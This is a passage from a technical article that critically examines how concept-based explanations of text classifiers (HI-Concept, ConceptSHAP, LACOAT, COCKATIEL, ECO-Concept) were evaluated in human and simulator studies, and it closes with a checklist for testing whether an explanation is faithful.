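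The concept thresholds could also account for much of the difference. Suppose the three strongest concepts score 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2, and a word has a token score of 0.8 in each map. HI-Concept's threshold of 0.1 keeps all three concepts, so the word's impact is $0.8\times0.95=0.76$. ConceptSHAP's threshold of 0.3 keeps only the first, so the impact is $0.8\times0.5=0.40$. The ratio is 1.9, close to the published ratio of 2, even though the maps are identical. If the program rescaled the weights to sum to 1 after applying the threshold, both impacts would be 0.8.

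AUROC would avoid both problems, because it depends only on whether the words people chose rank above the others in the same text. The published averages don't show that HI-Concept's highlights are twice as good, even at matching those choices.

### Ratings of LACOAT and of a method for code

Yu and colleagues asked four annotators to judge LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions. (The paper's appendix gives the number of texts as 100, but the published counts add up to 50.) The annotators saw the text, the prediction, a cluster from the last layer and a short description of the cluster, which ChatGPT wrote without being given the predicted label. The table shows the majority answers.

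| Judgement | 28 correct predictions | 22 wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is related to the text | 28 | 20 |
| The concept helps explain the prediction | 27 | 17 |
| The description helps explain the prediction | 16 | 1 |
| The description fits the concept | 17 | 5 |
| The description is relevant to the task | 17 | 6 |

The clusters did well, but the descriptions fitted only 22 of the 50 concepts. For wrong predictions, ChatGPT mostly wrote that it saw no relationship. The annotators tended to find this unhelpful, although it can be a sign that something went wrong. The results for the clusters are harder to interpret because the annotators knew the prediction. A last-layer cluster usually consists of reviews with the predicted label, so it tends to look relevant even if its more specific content had no influence.

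In a second study, four annotators each graded the explanations that LACOAT, integrated gradients and COCKATIEL produced for 100 texts. Grades ran from 1 (very useful) to 3 (not useful), and ties were possible. Individual annotators graded LACOAT's explanation at least as useful as both others for 72% to 87% of the texts. When the four annotators' grades were averaged, this figure was 89%.

Ties count in LACOAT's favour here. If someone picked all three grades at random, LACOAT would be at least as good as both others with a probability of

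$$\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac49+\tfrac19\right)=\tfrac{14}{27}\approx0.52$$

and an annotator who gave every method the same grade would produce a result of 100%. LACOAT's explanations also covered three layers, while each rival's covered only one. Yu and colleagues chose these settings to show each method at its best, but the study can't separate the value of LACOAT's concepts from the value of seeing more layers.

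In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to CodeBERT, an encoder for program code that they had fine-tuned to recognise programming languages. A token such as "<" can be a comparison operator or part of the tag that opens a PHP program, and its cluster can show which the model represents. Three researchers judged whether the top token alone indicated the language and whether the cluster helped.

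The token alone was enough to explain the prediction in 24.3% of cases. In another 37.0%, the token was not enough but the cluster helped, and in the remaining 38.7%, neither explained the prediction. Agreement was moderate, at 0.58 and 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators. The annotators saw the model's prediction and a language model's commentary on whether the cluster helped to explain it, so both could have influenced their answers. The study could have measured this influence by also showing them random clusters with equally confident commentary.

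### COCKATIEL and predicting the classifier

COCKATIEL's agreement with the annotated beer reviews varied widely by aspect. With 20 concepts, Jourdan and colleagues found F1 scores of 69.4 for appearance, 37.7 for aroma, 32.4 for palate and 48.4 for taste on 994 reviews. The classifier had learned only to predict whether a review's overall score was above 3. For each aspect, they used whichever of the 20 concepts had the highest F1 on those same reviews, which makes the results look better than they would on new reviews. They note that the test doesn't account for how much the concepts matter to the classifier.

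They left open whether the concepts help people predict the classifier's output. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this, along with how coherent the concepts are. The paper's own method, ECO-Concept, trains a new classifier and uses language models to make its concepts easier to understand, so it can't explain an existing BERT. COCKATIEL and ConceptSHAP, by contrast, explained a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

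In the coherence test, participants saw four highlighted examples and had to find the one that did not belong to the concept, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the other test, they predicted the classifier's output for a text, first without an explanation and then with one.

| Method | Odd one out, beer | Odd one out, IMDB | Odd one out, AG News | Output guessed, beer | Output guessed, AG News |
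|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | | | | 0.808 | 0.708 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.483 | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.833 | 0.783 |
| COCKATIEL | 0.633 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.833 |
| ECO-Concept | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.983 | 0.867 |

COCKATIEL's concepts are more coherent than ConceptSHAP's on all three datasets. Each method had 20 concepts per dataset and three people answered each question, so each result probably comes from 60 answers. With so few answers, differences of a few points mean little.

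The guessing test has a more serious problem. Participants saw the explanation for the same text whose predicted label they had to guess, including how much each concept contributed to each class. They could often read the answer from these contributions without understanding the classifier. The models were 80% to 90% accurate on these texts, so someone who labelled every text correctly would match the model on at most 90% of them. With COCKATIEL, participants matched the model on 96.7% of beer reviews, so they must also have guessed some of its mistakes, as expected if the explanation revealed the predicted label. Their average confidence was still lower than without an explanation (4.13 compared with 4.52).

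*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this leak by separating learning from testing. A simulator first studies the task and some examples with explanations, then predicts the classifier's output for new texts without explanations. Using language models as simulators allowed thousands of comparisons. The type of factorisation used in COCKATIEL ranked first.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models used as simulators often just solve the classification task themselves. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations improved scores only slightly.

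Replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. An explanation that gave only the class's real name as its concept beat every concept method, because it revealed what the anonymous label stood for. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models may make better use of explanations. The result still matters for human studies, because people can also mistake a description of the class for an explanation of the classifier.

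### Confirmation by keywords

Readers make a similar mistake when they accept a concept because its highlighted words suit the label. Suppose six in ten content words in a sports report are words that people associate with sport. Three content words chosen at random will then include at least two such words in 65% of reports:

$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648$$

A map with no connection to the classifier would therefore look convincing most of the time.

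Zhao and colleagues' basketball story shows how hard it is to judge a map by its words. BERT labelled the story "Sports", while the dataset labels it "World". The dataset's label may be wrong, since a report on a quarter-final belongs under "Sports" by any ordinary standard. Zhao and colleagues write that HI-Concept "could precisely point out why" BERT chose its label, but the country names in HI-Concept's map suit "World" better, and deleting them might even make BERT more confident in "Sports".

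ConceptSHAP's map, with words such as "leads" and "on thursday", looks worse. But it may correctly show what evoked the concept, and the problem may be that the concept hardly affects the label. "Leads" could also be good evidence for "Sports", since the story begins with one team leading another by 44 to 42. To decide between these possibilities, one would delete each map's words, measure how far its concept score falls, and then remove each concept from BERT's real [CLS] state. Zhao and colleagues report neither test for this story. Even if "dream team" and "game" did influence BERT, deleting them might not change the label, because "basketball", "halftime" and "quarterfinal" would remain.

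Using language models to write explanations can make the problem worse. When Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the predicted label, it described a relationship between the text, the concept and the label even when the label was wrong.

Defenders reply that these explanations are debugging aids. Zhao and colleagues describe HI-Concept as "an assistive tool" that users should not accept as ground truth. A developer can use a doubtful explanation as a hint and check it before changing anything. While using LACOAT to examine misclassified reviews, Yu and colleagues found many whose dataset labels were wrong. Anyone can confirm such an error by reading the review, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

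This is a good defence when the explanation suggests a problem that someone then checks, but it is weaker when the explanation looks fine. A developer who sees "plot" and "dragged" highlighted in a negative review has no reason to keep looking, and won't discover that the classifier responds to "but". To show that a method helps with debugging, researchers could plant faults in classifiers and compare how many developers find with real maps and with random ones.

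### A checklist for accepting an explanation

1. **Write down the full claim before testing it.** Name the text, the class, the concept, the highlighted tokens and the concept's name.
2. **Check that the concept is present.** If its score before normalisation is below the threshold, reject the explanation.
3. **Remove the concept from the real hidden state.** Compare the change in the logit with 99 control changes of the same size, including changes along other concepts' directions. The concept's effect should be among the five largest of the 100.
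4. **Delete the highlighted tokens in two ways,** for example by masking them and by blocking attention to them. The concept score should fall further than for at least 95% of random sets with the same number of content words.
5. **Test the name on unseen texts with the same predicted label.** The people who sort the texts should not see the highlighted words.
6. **Mix in false explanations.** If readers approve of random maps as often as real ones, disregard their approval.
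7. **Allow for the number of concepts.** If none of 20 concepts matters, one will still pass a 5% test on average, so use a stricter limit or confirm the result on new texts.

The results of steps 3 to 5 determine what to do with the explanation:

| Concept affects the class | Tokens evoke the concept | Name fits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept it for this text |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep the concept and the map, but replace the name with example texts |
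| Yes | No | Yes | Report the concept without the map |
| Yes | No | No | Report only that this direction affects the class |
| No | Yes | Yes | Use it to describe what the hidden state contains, but reject it as a reason for the label |
| No | Any other combination | | Reject it |
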